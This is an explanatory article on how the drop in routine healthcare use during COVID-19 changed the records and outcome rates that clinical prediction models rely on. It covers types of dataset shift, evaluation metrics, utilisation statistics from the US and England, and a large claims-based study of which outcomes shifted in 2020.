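# How the COVID-19 disruption of routine healthcare shifted the data behind health-record prediction models

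## What do health-record models read, and what does it mean for their data to shift?

A health-record prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses electronic health records or insurance claims to estimate a patient's risk of a future event, such as death within six months, a return to the hospital within 30 days, or a first diagnosis of diabetes. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who need attention soon. The models learn from past patients' records, so they work only as long as new records resemble the old ones in the ways that matter for the prediction. The COVID-19 pandemic reduced that resemblance in 2020. Patients put off checkups, screening and planned procedures, so many of the entries these models rely on stopped appearing, whether or not the patients' health had changed.

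An electronic health record is the file a hospital or clinic keeps to treat a patient. It holds time-stamped test results, vital signs, diagnosis and procedure codes, drug orders, imaging and clinicians' notes. Insurance claims are the bills that providers send to insurers. They list coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, often without test results. Claims can cover a patient's care across different providers, whereas a health record usually covers only care within the system that keeps it. Neither was designed for research, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives drug studies that use both. FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) warns that claims exist to support payment and may record a disease inaccurately or omit it, and that the contents of a health record depend on each provider's habits of care and documentation.

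### From a patient's history to a row of features

Before a model can use a file like this, the developer has to convert it. The developer picks a prediction date and turns the records from a fixed period before it into a list of numbers, called features. The developer then notes whether the event occurred during an outcome window that starts on the same date. That yes or no is the outcome, or label.

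Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, built prediction models from the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Each patient contributed one row per month, with over 15,000 features. Most of these features indicate whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, drug, lab measurement or type of specialist visit appeared in the past 30 days. The models predicted whether a given event would follow in the next three months. For someone who sees a doctor twice a year, these 30-day indicators will all be zero in most months. Ji and colleagues therefore rebuilt their models for five common diagnoses with a 365-day look-back. The performance gap between a year-old model and a new one was highly correlated across the two look-backs, so they expected the choice of window to make little difference to their conclusions.

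Other developers use counts and summaries. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) built models to predict death within 180 days for oncology patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted how often each of 31 groups of conditions had appeared in a patient's codes, once over the whole history and once over the past 180 days. For the 100 most common lab results, they took the minimum, the maximum, the spread, the first and last values, the number of results, and the share that a clinician had ordered as urgent. After pruning, 559 features remained.

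A model also needs a value where the record has none. Parikh and colleagues used zero for missing counts and the median of all patients' values for missing lab results. These are common choices, but they mean that a patient who has had no blood drawn for six months enters the model with typical lab results.

### What has to happen before an item exists

What reaches the model depends on the patient's health, on the patient's contact with care, and on someone recording what was found or done. The FDA notes that a record arises "only if there is an interaction of the patient with the health care system". It also lists ways a lab result can go missing: the clinician may not have ordered the test, the patient may not have had it done, the lab may have run it without the result reaching the database, or the result may have been lost when someone prepared the data for analysis. Any of these can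 happen without a change in the patient's blood.

The way care is recorded can also change while the care itself stays the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a model the Mayo Clinic runs to predict which inpatients need palliative care. The monitoring team noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data, so the model missed them. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old feature.

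A test that nobody performed has no result to be missing. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, illustrate this with lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Two patients in their example have results of 4.2 and 1.1. Two others never had the test, and an analyst who needs a number in every cell enters −1 for them. The lactate column now contains information about both the patient's chemistry and the clinician's decision to test. Shahin and colleagues prove that when that decision depends on the lactate level itself, nobody can tell from the records alone how much of a prediction comes from each.

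### When the order predicts better than the result

The decision to order a test can greatly help a model predict a patient's outcome. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year and examined who was still alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 lab tests, whether a patient had had the test, regardless of its result, had a statistically significant link with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. They then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

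Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients they aren't worried about, so the timing of a test can indicate how sick a patient is even when the result is normal.

Having a test on record was associated with a higher chance of death for 211 of the 233 tests and a lower chance for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine checkups. The drop in testing in 2020 therefore need not have pushed predictions in one direction. A model of this kind could predict a lower risk when an emergency test is missing and a higher risk when a checkup is missing.

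Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs, so their comparison does not show that test timing would predict better than test results in a full model. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained much larger models on 42.9 million US hospital admissions, using demographics, admission details and the itemized charges from the first day. For one heart attack patient, the charges include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a monitored bed. A reader can guess from these what the doctors suspected without seeing any results. The models predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, and 0.5 is chance. The published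 benchmark, which used full records including notes and lab values, reached 0.95. The two results come from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but clinicians' actions evidently provide much of the information these models use to predict.

Models vary in how much they rely on records of clinicians' decisions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations of a widely known alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Its AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when evaluators dropped predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. For an updated version, a similar cut-off lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

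Some developers deliberately make their models depend on which values are missing. They add a "missing indicator", a feature that flags when a value is absent, because the absence may itself be informative about the patient's condition, as *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) explains. Statisticians call the general phenomenon informative presence. It helps prediction as long as clinicians and patients behave as they did in the training data.

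### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from and that of the data it meets in use. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

The main types of shift differ in which factor changes. The definitions below follow Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, who call label shift "prior probability shift" and conditional shift "concept shift".

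**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, if a clinic takes on the residents of a new retirement community, its average patient becomes much older, but a 78-year-old with a given set of blood results has the same risk of dying as before.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y), how often the outcome occurs or is recorded. Ji and colleagues give an example from kidney care, where laboratories use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched from an older formula to a newer one with its own code. For a model that predicted "low kidney function by the old formula", the outcome was then recorded far less often, although patients' kidneys had not changed. When Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of the outcome into one, its frequency stayed at around 3% over the years. They use the term for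 any change in P(Y), but the strict definition also requires that P(X|Y) stay fixed.

**Conditional shift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that patients with the same features now have a different risk. In the same claims data, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who went on to have an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a change in what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for.

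These types of shift overlap. Suppose 2% of patients have an outcome, and a certain pattern of features is ten times as common among them as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that pattern has a risk of about 17%. If the outcome rate halves to 1% and P(X|Y) stays the same, which is label shift in the strict sense, that patient's risk drops to about 9%, so P(Y|X) has changed as well. Researchers also speak of domain shift and missingness shift, where the link between a patient's health and the record of it changes.

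### Why a model can get worse on one measure and not another

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a fault halves every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but calibration gets worse. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. One of the cancer models that Parikh and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.87 but systematically underestimated the risk of death.

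In practice, a hospital usually acts when a prediction reaches a threshold, so the measure that matters is sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged. Parikh and colleagues set their models to flag 2% of patients. Of those flagged by their best-ranking model, which had an AUC of 0.88, 51.3% died within 180 days, compared with 3.4% of the rest. These figures imply that the model flagged only about a quarter of the patients who died. The threshold was a predicted risk of 27%. If every prediction were halved and the threshold stayed the same, the model would flag only patients who would previously have scored 54% or more. This would lower sensitivity without changing the AUC.

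The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The score reflects both ranking and calibration, but it also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.038 when 4% of patients have the outcome and 0.020 when 2% do. So the Brier score can improve in a year when fewer outcomes are recorded, even if the model hasn't improved.

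AUC can also mislead in the other direction, by falling while a model's predictions stay accurate. For example, a model that correctly assigns patients to a group with a 2% risk or a group with a 20% risk has an AUC of 0.73 when the groups are the same size. If most low-risk patients stop coming, so that nine in ten of those left are high-risk, the AUC falls to 0.55. The predicted risks are still correct, but the patients are harder to tell apart because most now have the same risk. This is pure covariate shift, whereas under strict label shift the AUC stays the same but calibration gets worse.

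In the clinical literature up to January 2021, calibration worsened over time more often than ranking did. Guo and colleagues found that calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, while ranking had clearly worsened in only 3 of 12. Those three studies all used data from the same Boston hospital.

### When patients stop coming

Most of the examples so far involve a change in the patients, in payment rules or in codes. A general drop in the use of care instead leaves gaps in the histories of patients who remain in the records. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) illustrates the effect with a simulation. With complete hospital histories, the record showed which of two diagnoses came first for 76.8% of pairs. When three-quarters of the encounters were removed, that fell to 12.9%, even though both diagnoses were still present for 79.4% of pairs. Removing a similar amount of data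 by dropping whole patients did much less harm.

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer stays home for six months. If the hospital fills gaps as Parikh and colleagues did, it sets the patient's recent count of cancer codes to zero and the blood results to the median. Both were among the strongest predictors of death in the Parikh models. The lifetime count of cancer codes would stay the same and soften the effect, but the predicted risk would probably still fall. A patient who has recovered could have the same gap, and FDA notes that the data do not distinguish a patient who has dropped out of care from one who has no visits because an illness has resolved or worsened. In an ordinary year, a model has learned roughly what such gaps tend to mean, but that pattern may not hold when contact with care changes faster than health does.

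## How did routine healthcare use change in 2020?

In April 2020, US patients made nearly 60% fewer outpatient visits than in the first week of March. English general practices recorded six common blood tests 77% to 92% less often than a year earlier. Most of this care resumed within months, but some moved to the telephone or the home, and some never took place.

The United States declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and states then ordered residents to stay at home. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) recommended that providers see urgent cases first and delay non-urgent care to slow the spread of the virus in healthcare settings (Lange, Ritchey and colleagues, 2020, *Potential Indirect Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Use of Emergency Departments*). In surveys cited in *Trends in the Use of Telehealth*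 (Koonin, Hoots and colleagues, 2020), 41% to 42% of US adults said they had delayed or avoided care because of concerns about COVID-19, and 12% said they had avoided urgent or emergency care.

A patient whose visit is missing from the April counts may have had it in September, had it by video, or not had it at all. Some people no longer needed a visit because staying home had prevented the infection or injury that would have led to it.

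### Office and emergency visits

The 60% figure comes from *The Impact of COVID-19 on Outpatient Visits in 2020* (Mehrotra, Chernew and colleagues, 2021), which used scheduling software data from practices with more than 50,000 providers and counted in-person and remote visits together. Weekly visits returned to their early-March level by October and stayed there through December. Because visits normally rise in winter, they were still 5% to 6% below the usual seasonal level at the end of 2020. Weekly totals would have climbed well above normal if patients had made up the visits they missed in spring, but they did not, so that shortfall remained at the end of the year. From March through December, visits to pediatricians and lung specialists were 27% below the early-March rate, compared with 10% for adult primary care and 8% for rheumatologists. These figures aren't adjusted for season, which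 exaggerates the drop in pediatrics, where visits are always low in summer.

Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues (2020) measured emergency care in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits*, using a CDC network that covers about 73% of US emergency visits. Between March 29 and April 25, 2020, hospitals in the network recorded 1.2 million emergency visits a week, down 42% from 2.1 million in the same weeks of 2019. Visits were lowest in the week of April 12–18 and were still 26% below the previous year's level at the end of May. More hospitals reported to the network in 2020 than in 2019, so the real fall was probably somewhat larger.

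Part of this drop was harmless. Visits for sprains and ear infections fell steeply, and family doctors or urgent care clinics can often treat those. Among children aged 10 and under, visits for influenza fell by 97%, and much of that may have been a real decline in influenza. But visits for heart attacks also fell, by 1,156 a week, while visits for cardiac arrest rose by 472 a week. COVID-19 may have caused some of the arrests, but Hartnett and colleagues suspect that some people with dangerous symptoms were waiting too long to seek care.

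Emergency visits dropped again in the following winter, to about 25% below the previous year's level between late December 2020 and mid-January 2021 (Adjemian, Hartnett and colleagues, 2021, *COVID-19 Pandemic–Associated Changes in Emergency Department Visits*). Other countries had similar or larger falls in the first wave. In Northern Italy, emergency visits for anything other than COVID-19 were 66% lower during the 2020 lockdown than a year before, according to *Non-COVID-19 patients in times of pandemic*.

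### Visits by video and telephone

Until March 2020, Medicare paid for remote visits mainly in rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to a clinic for them. The government then waived most of these limits. Patients anywhere could have remote visits at home, even with a doctor they had never met, and could receive many services by telephone without video. According to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), the share of eligible patients in traditional Medicare who had at least one remote service rose from 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7% in the second.

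Koonin and colleagues studied four large companies that offer remote visits in every state. In the last week of March 2020, these companies handled 154% more visits than in the same week of 2019. Even then, only about one visit in six concerned COVID-19.

*In-Person and Telehealth Ambulatory Contacts and Costs* (Weiner, Bandeian and colleagues, 2021) compared the claims of 36.6 million people with private insurance from March through June of 2019 and 2020, excluding hospital stays, emergency care and services that insurers would not cover remotely. In-person contacts fell from 1.63 to 1.02 per person, while remote contacts rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Remote care therefore made up for about half of the loss, and total contacts fell by 18%. The share of people with any contact dropped from 51.8% to 42.2%.

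Remote visits replaced in-person visits best where the doctor doesn't need to touch the patient. Mental health visits held steady at 0.23 per person, with 46% of them remote. Visits to surgeons fell from 0.14 to 0.10 per person, and only 9% of the remaining visits were remote. Mehrotra and colleagues, by contrast, found that mental health visits fell 15% below the early-March rate over the rest of 2020. The two samples differ, and the scheduling software may have missed some unscheduled telephone calls that appeared on insurance bills.

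Remote visits also helped existing patients more than new ones. Contacts between patients and practices they had not used in the previous three years fell by 39%, about twice the overall decline, and only 16% of the remaining contacts of this kind were remote.

### Cancer screening and treatment

Cancer screening, the clearest example of care that can wait, nearly stopped. Across 20 US healthcare institutions, breast screening in April 2020 was 89% below its level a year earlier, according to *US Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and the American College of Chest Physicians had recommended delaying mammograms, colonoscopies and lung cancer surveillance, according to *Impact of COVID-19 on Cancer-Related Care in the United States*. *Cancer Screening Recommendations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives other causes: hospitals moved staff to pandemic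 work, and people who lost their jobs could also lose their insurance.

Patients at one inner-city hospital began missing more mammogram appointments before screening stopped. *Trends in Breast Cancer Screening in a Safety-Net Hospital* reports that they missed 40% of their appointments in March 2020, compared with 21% over the preceding months. The hospital performed no screening mammograms in April, and its total for 2020 was 60% of the previous year's.

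Many patients who postponed cancer screening in 2020 soon came back. *Evolving Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer-Related Encounters* reports that, in its US data, breast screening was 21% above its 2019 level by early July and colorectal screening was only 3% below. Louisiana women on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, returned more slowly. *Comparison of Screening Mammogram Rates Before vs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* shows that their mammogram rate fell almost to zero in April and remained about 30% below normal from May through August.

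Some colorectal screening moved from the clinic to the home. *Changes in Cancer Screening in the US During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Fedewa, Star and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey to compare 2018 with 2020. The share of adults who reported a colonoscopy in the past year fell by 16%, the share who reported a stool test rose by 7%, and colorectal screening overall did not change. Breast screening fell by 6% and cervical screening by 11%. These declines are far smaller than the April figures because they cover a whole year, and people who answered during 2020 could also count tests from late 2019.

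Patients who were further along in cancer care seem to have lost less of it. *US Cancer Screening Recommendations* cites a 71% fall in breast biopsies among older patients in April 2020, but only a 20.5% fall in breast surgery between February and April. These figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough. Mehrotra and colleagues found that visits to oncologists from March through December were 13% below the early-March rate, one of the smaller declines among the specialties. Weiner and colleagues found almost no change in contacts for cancer among the privately insured. Neither count separates chemotherapy from checkups, but both suggest that patients already in treatment kept most of their appointments.

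### Tests, prescriptions and new diagnoses in England

Nearly everyone in England is registered with a general practice, so practice records can be used to measure routine care for almost the whole population. *Eleven key measures for monitoring general practice clinical activity during COVID-19* (Fisher, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) covered 48 million adults using OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analyzing patient records. In April 2020, the first full month of lockdown, the typical practice's rate of cholesterol testing was 92% lower than in April 2019. The rate of HbA1c tests, which track blood sugar in diabetes, was 88% lower. Full blood counts fell by 77% and kidney tests by 78%. Doctors order these two tests to investigate illness as well as for routine monitoring, which may be why they fell slightly less.

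A year later, all six blood tests were within 15% of their old rate, but blood pressure checks were still down 42%. The National Health Service (NHS) had paused its Health Checks, which look for early signs of heart disease and diabetes, and this probably explains much of the gap. Fisher and colleagues also note that patients may have measured their blood pressure at home, and practices do not record home readings consistently. Some of the missing checks may therefore have taken place but not been recorded.

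In *Diagnosis of physical and mental health conditions in primary care*, Williams, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) studied the records of about 241,000 people in Salford, a deprived city in Greater Manchester. Prescriptions rose just before the lockdown of March 23, presumably because patients stocked up, and then fell less than other kinds of entry in the records. But from March through May, doctors issued 36% fewer first prescriptions of the diabetes drug metformin than expected from earlier years, and 39% fewer of the most common type of antidepressant.

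First diagnoses of type 2 diabetes were 49% lower than expected, those of circulatory disease 43%, and those of anxiety and depression 50%. Doctors might have made the diagnoses and failed to record them, particularly since the NHS had paused the payments that reward practices for recording certain care. Williams and colleagues therefore also counted first prescriptions, which practice software logs automatically, and found that these had fallen too. They concluded that this ruled out poor recording as the explanation. It certainly can't be the main one. First metformin prescriptions fell somewhat less than diabetes diagnoses, but the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap widely.

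The Salford pattern held across England. *Time trends in newly recorded diagnoses of 19 long term conditions* (Russell, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 million people and estimated how many diagnoses there would have been if earlier trends had continued. In the first pandemic year, diagnoses of all 19 conditions were below the expected number. Diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, were 56% below, while those of stroke were only 9% below. A stroke usually sends a patient to the hospital, whereas someone with a chronic cough can put off seeing a doctor for a long time.

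### Nursing homes and care at home

Nursing homes had to keep looking after their residents throughout the pandemic, and care suffered because of outbreaks and staff shortages. *Case comparison of nursing homes during COVID-19* (Vogelsmeier, Popejoy and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2.2 million confirmed cases and 150,000 resident deaths in US nursing homes. In Poland, a third of nursing-home residents had caught the virus by the end of 2020, and *The coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic in nursing homes* describes the strain of fewer workers doing the same tasks. Homes also restricted visits from relatives, according to *Crisis management and relational work in Swiss nursing homes during COVID-19*.

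In Japan, more older people began to receive regular home visits from a doctor. *Changes in Home-visit Care Utilization and Outcomes* (Sun, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) used national claims data. Its totals work out to about 14,200 new patients a month before 2020 and 17,700 in 2020, a rise of 24%, though some of this may reflect the aging of the population. Among new patients with cancer, the share admitted to the hospital within 90 days fell from 37.4% to 32.6%, and the share who died at home rose from 27.5% to 32.5%. Hospitals had cut back their palliative care beds, so dying patients who would once have gone there received care at home.

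### Which patients lost the most contact

Healthcare use fell much more among children than among adults. Weiner and colleagues found that outpatient contacts fell by 52% among children aged five and under, compared with 15% among people aged 50 to 64. Some of the fall among children would have happened anyway, because the study followed the same children from one year to the next and babies need fewer checkups as they grow. Hartnett and colleagues' figures for emergency visits do not have this problem, and they also show the largest fall among the youngest patients, at 72% for children aged 10 and under. Women's emergency visits fell by 45% and men's by 37%.

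Patients with several chronic illnesses also appear to have lost a lot of care. In the claims that Weiner and colleagues analyzed, contacts fell from 5.58 to 4.18 for people with three or more chronic conditions and stayed at 0.58 for those with none. Part of this difference would have appeared without the pandemic, because the analysis counted only conditions that a doctor had treated in 2019. The first group therefore consists of people who saw doctors often that year, and such people tend to have fewer visits the next year.

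Healthcare contacts fell by 22% in the least deprived neighborhoods and by 12% in the most deprived. The early outbreaks may explain some of this difference, since contacts fell by 31% in the worst-hit states and 16% elsewhere. People in deprived areas still ended up with fewer contacts because they had started with fewer. Disadvantaged groups fared worse in cancer screening. *Reduction in Standard Cancer Screening in 2020 throughout the U.S* (Dennis, Hsu and Arrington, 2021) found that most declines were larger among American Indian and Alaska Native, Hispanic and multiracial adults. In Japan, breast screening fell by 0.5 percentage points overall between 2019 and 2022, but by 3.1 points among the least educated women, according to *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in Cancer Screening Participation*.

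### What came back and what lasted

| Service | Furthest point from normal | When | Later level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits, US | Nearly 60% below early March | April 2020 | Early-March level by October; 5–6% below the seasonal norm at year's end | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| Emergency visits, US | 42% below 2019 | March 29–April 25, 2020 | 26% below in late May; about 25% below the next winter | Hartnett and colleagues; Adjemian and colleagues |
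| Breast screening, US | 89% below 2019 | April 2020 | 21% above 2019 by early July | *US Cancer Screening Recommendations*; *Evolving Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer-Related Encounters* |
| Cholesterol tests, England | 92% below 2019 | April 2020 | 13% below in April 2021 | Fisher and colleagues |
| Blood pressure checks, England | 86% below 2019 | April 2020 | 42% below in April 2021 | Fisher and colleagues |
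| New COPD diagnoses, England | 56% below expectation | March 2020–February 2021 | 16% below in total by November 2024 | Russell and colleagues |
| Remote care, traditional Medicare | 46.7% of eligible patients | April–June 2020 | 12.5% in April–June 2025 | KFF |

English doctors recorded 23% fewer new cases of type 2 diabetes than expected in the first pandemic year, but delayed diagnoses brought the total since March 2020 to within 1% of expectation by November 2024. Russell and colleagues found no similar recovery in COPD or asthma diagnoses, which were each still about 16% below expectation. Depression diagnoses were 28% below expectation, a shortfall of roughly 735,000, but the pandemic can't explain all of that, because the rate fell again between 2022 and 2024. Chronic kidney disease diagnoses were 35% above expectation after a surge that began in 2022.

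Screening recovered less fully in some clinics that serve poorer patients. *Temporal and geographic analyses of colorectal cancer screening* reports that at a large community health center in Los Angeles, 9.3% of eligible patients had colorectal cancer screening in an average month before the pandemic and 5.9% in the rest of 2020. The rate rose to 7.5%, then fell to 6.7% in the year to May 2024. In a US public program for breast and cervical screening, volumes were steady through 2021 but fell below pre-pandemic averages again in the second half of 2022, according to *Changes in Screening Test Volume*.

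Of the changes in 2020, the rise in telemedicine has most clearly lasted, although use is well below its peak. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) gives the share of patients who had at least one remote visit in a year, among all who used a service that Medicare covers remotely. That share was 48% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 25% in both 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025. KFF's figure of 12.5% for spring 2025 is lower because it covers a single quarter, which gives each patient less time to have a remote visit. KFF describes current use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but the true increase is larger because KFF's baseline, the first quarter of 2020, includes the first weeks of the boom.

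Mental health care has stayed remote much more than other care. Medical Economics' *Telehealth has become ‘essential’ for older Medicare patients* (2026) reports that nearly half of Medicare patients' outpatient mental health visits from 2021 to 2023 were by video or telephone. Congress has made home-based remote care permanent for mental health, but most of the other payment changes are still temporary. Coverage of many remote services lapsed during the October 2025 government shutdown before Congress restored it retroactively, and the current extension runs until December 31, 2027.

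## Which model inputs and outcome rates shifted?

The most detailed evidence comes from the claims study by Ji and colleagues, who built models for 242 outcomes and checked each year whether the previous year's model had become outdated. By their test, the models for 62 outcomes, about a quarter, were outdated in 2020. They also found 781 features whose recorded frequency changed between 2019 and 2020.

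Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia-area insurer, provided the data and some of the funding. The claims run from 2014 to mid-2021, and each person has an average of 34 monthly rows, dated the first of the month. Most features cover the 30 days before that date, and the outcome window covers the three months after it. A row was included only if the person had been enrolled for at least 95% of the previous year and either remained enrolled three months later or had died. People who lost their insurance along with their job in spring 2020 therefore dropped out of the data.

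Ji and colleagues picked common outcomes: 100 first-time diagnoses, 100 abnormal lab results and 42 groups of procedures. For each diagnosis, they excluded patients who already had the condition. Checking for this required three years of history per person, which cut the sample from over 1.6 million people to about 870,000.

All 242 outcomes are entries in a claims file. The outcome "high cholesterol", for example, means a lab reported a value above 239 mg/dL within the three months. A patient with a cholesterol of 280 mg/dL who never has the blood test does not have the outcome.

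### How the test works

A "task" in this study is one outcome in one year, and there were 1,010 of them. For colonoscopy in 2020, the test went as follows:

1. Train one logistic regression on the 2019 rows and another on the 2020 rows. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a patient has, and converts the total into a probability.
2. Compare the two models on a first set of 2020 rows. Drop the task if fewer than 25 patients had the outcome in either year, if either model ranked patients no better than chance, or if the 2020 model had no clear lead.
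3. Score both models on a second set of 2020 rows, from patients who played no part in the earlier steps, and calculate the difference in AUC.
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
5. Call the task shifted if the difference is statistically significant and larger than 0.01.

Step 4 uses shuffling because, if the two models were equally good, it wouldn't matter which had produced which prediction. Ji and colleagues converted the predictions to ranks, swapped the two models' ranks for a random selection of patients, and recalculated the difference between the models. They repeated this 2,000 times and counted how often the shuffled difference exceeded the real one. They swapped all of a patient's rows together because a person's monthly records resemble each other. With so many tasks, some would give a positive result by chance, so they also applied a correction that aims to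 keep false positives to 5% of the positive results.

The 2020 model was trained on data from the same year on which it was tested, which no hospital could have done at the time. The difference in AUC therefore measures how much the 2019 model lost by not being trained on 2020 data. For a first diagnosis of headache, the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.616 on the 2020 data, and the 2020 model had an AUC of 0.634. The difference of 0.018 is modest, but the 2019 model's AUC was only 0.116 above the chance level of 0.5.

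Ji and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of models might have produced a different list of shifted tasks. They chose logistic regression after trying four methods on the five most common diagnoses. Its average AUC was 0.667, against 0.674 for random forests and 0.670 for boosted trees, both of which can capture more complex patterns. Logistic regression was therefore about as accurate in ordinary use, but the more complex models might have lost accuracy at a different rate over time.

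### The 62 outcomes that shifted in 2020

| Kind of outcome | Tested in 2020 | Shifted | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 100 | 33 | Cough, fever, acute bronchitis, headache, colon polyps, abnormal breast imaging, obesity, cataract, vitamin D deficiency |
| Procedures | 42 | 10 | Colonoscopy, breast and cervical screening, vaccination, preventive checkups, eye services, spirometry |
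| Abnormal lab results | 100 | 19 | High cholesterol, low vitamin D, low iron saturation, low lymphocytes, high magnesium |

Many of these outcomes are related. The list includes colonoscopy and three diagnoses that doctors often make during one (colon polyps, diverticulosis and hemorrhoids). It also includes breast screening and abnormal breast imaging, as well as four cholesterol lab results and a diagnosis of "pure hypercholesterolemia". One skipped appointment can therefore affect several outcomes, so the 62 shifts probably have far fewer than 62 separate causes.

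The list includes many conditions that patients can live with for a while, such as warts, moles, earwax, dry eyes and knee pain. The respiratory diagnoses are harder to interpret. Fewer people saw a doctor about a cough in 2020, but COVID-19 also causes coughs, and other infections such as influenza became rarer. The pandemic may not explain every shift in the 19 lab results, since eight of them had also shifted at least once in earlier years.

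Office visits, surgery and type 2 diabetes were among the 242 outcomes but are not among the 62. Office visits fell sharply in 2020, but if everyone's chance of seeing a doctor drops by a similar proportion, the old model keeps its AUC while predicting far too many visits. The list of 62 therefore misses outcomes for which only the calibration got worse.

The comparison also covers whole years, so the "2020 model" was trained on a mixture of ordinary and disrupted months. For the first three prediction dates of 2020 (January 1, February 1 and March 1), the 30-day features all predate the national emergency, while the outcome windows extend to the end of March, April and May, respectively. A comparison limited to the spring would probably have found larger differences for many outcomes.

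In contrast, including the calendar month as a feature can raise a model's AUC, because each AUC pools all twelve months. A model trained on 2020 data can learn that few colonoscopies took place in the three months after April 1 and rank the April rows below the September rows. This raises its AUC but does not help a doctor choose between two patients on the same day. Ji and colleagues report one AUC per year, so the share of each difference that comes from timing alone is unknown.

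### Finding the features that changed

For the inputs, Ji and colleagues used a different method and left out January to March. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a row came from 2019 or 2020. If the records of the two years had looked alike, the model could have done no better than chance. They set it to give most features a weight of zero, keeping only those that helped tell the years apart. They then tested each remaining feature separately for a change in frequency, again correcting for the number of tests, and found a significant change in 781.

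That is about 5% of the more than 15,000 features, but the count is a poor measure of the size of the disruption. When several features carry the same information, this kind of model tends to keep one and discard the rest, so other features may have changed too. But the study had roughly 8 million rows a year, enough to make even a trivial change statistically significant. The test for each feature also treats rows as independent, although the same people appear month after month. The direction of the changes is more informative than the count, and other datasets can show how large they were.

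### Office visits and telemedicine

Office and emergency visits became less frequent in the claims, and telemedicine became more frequent. Friedman, Gervasi and colleagues (2022), in *Telemedicine Catches On*, counted visits at the same insurer. Members' in-person visits to primary care doctors fell 82%, from 81,457 in the week of March 4, 2020, to 14,943 five weeks later. Visits to specialists fell 76%. By the week of September 30, primary care visits were still 22% below their March level and specialist visits 33% below. The real shortfalls may have been a little smaller, because the count excludes claims that reached the insurer after October 31.

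Telemedicine visits rose from 1,151 in the week of March 4 to a peak of 76,186 in the week of April 22. Remote visits had been extremely rare for most members, so a model trained on 2019 claims had few examples to learn from.

The telemedicine visits in pre-pandemic data also differed in kind from later ones. In the first ten weeks of 2020, about 30% of the insurer's telemedicine visits were for respiratory problems and 27% for mental health, according to counts from Friedman and colleagues. From March 11 through October, the shares were 5% and 35%. Larger proportions of users were 65 or older, had a chronic illness, or had recently been in the hospital. As a model input, a telemedicine visit used to indicate a younger person with a sore throat, but now it often indicated someone in regular treatment.

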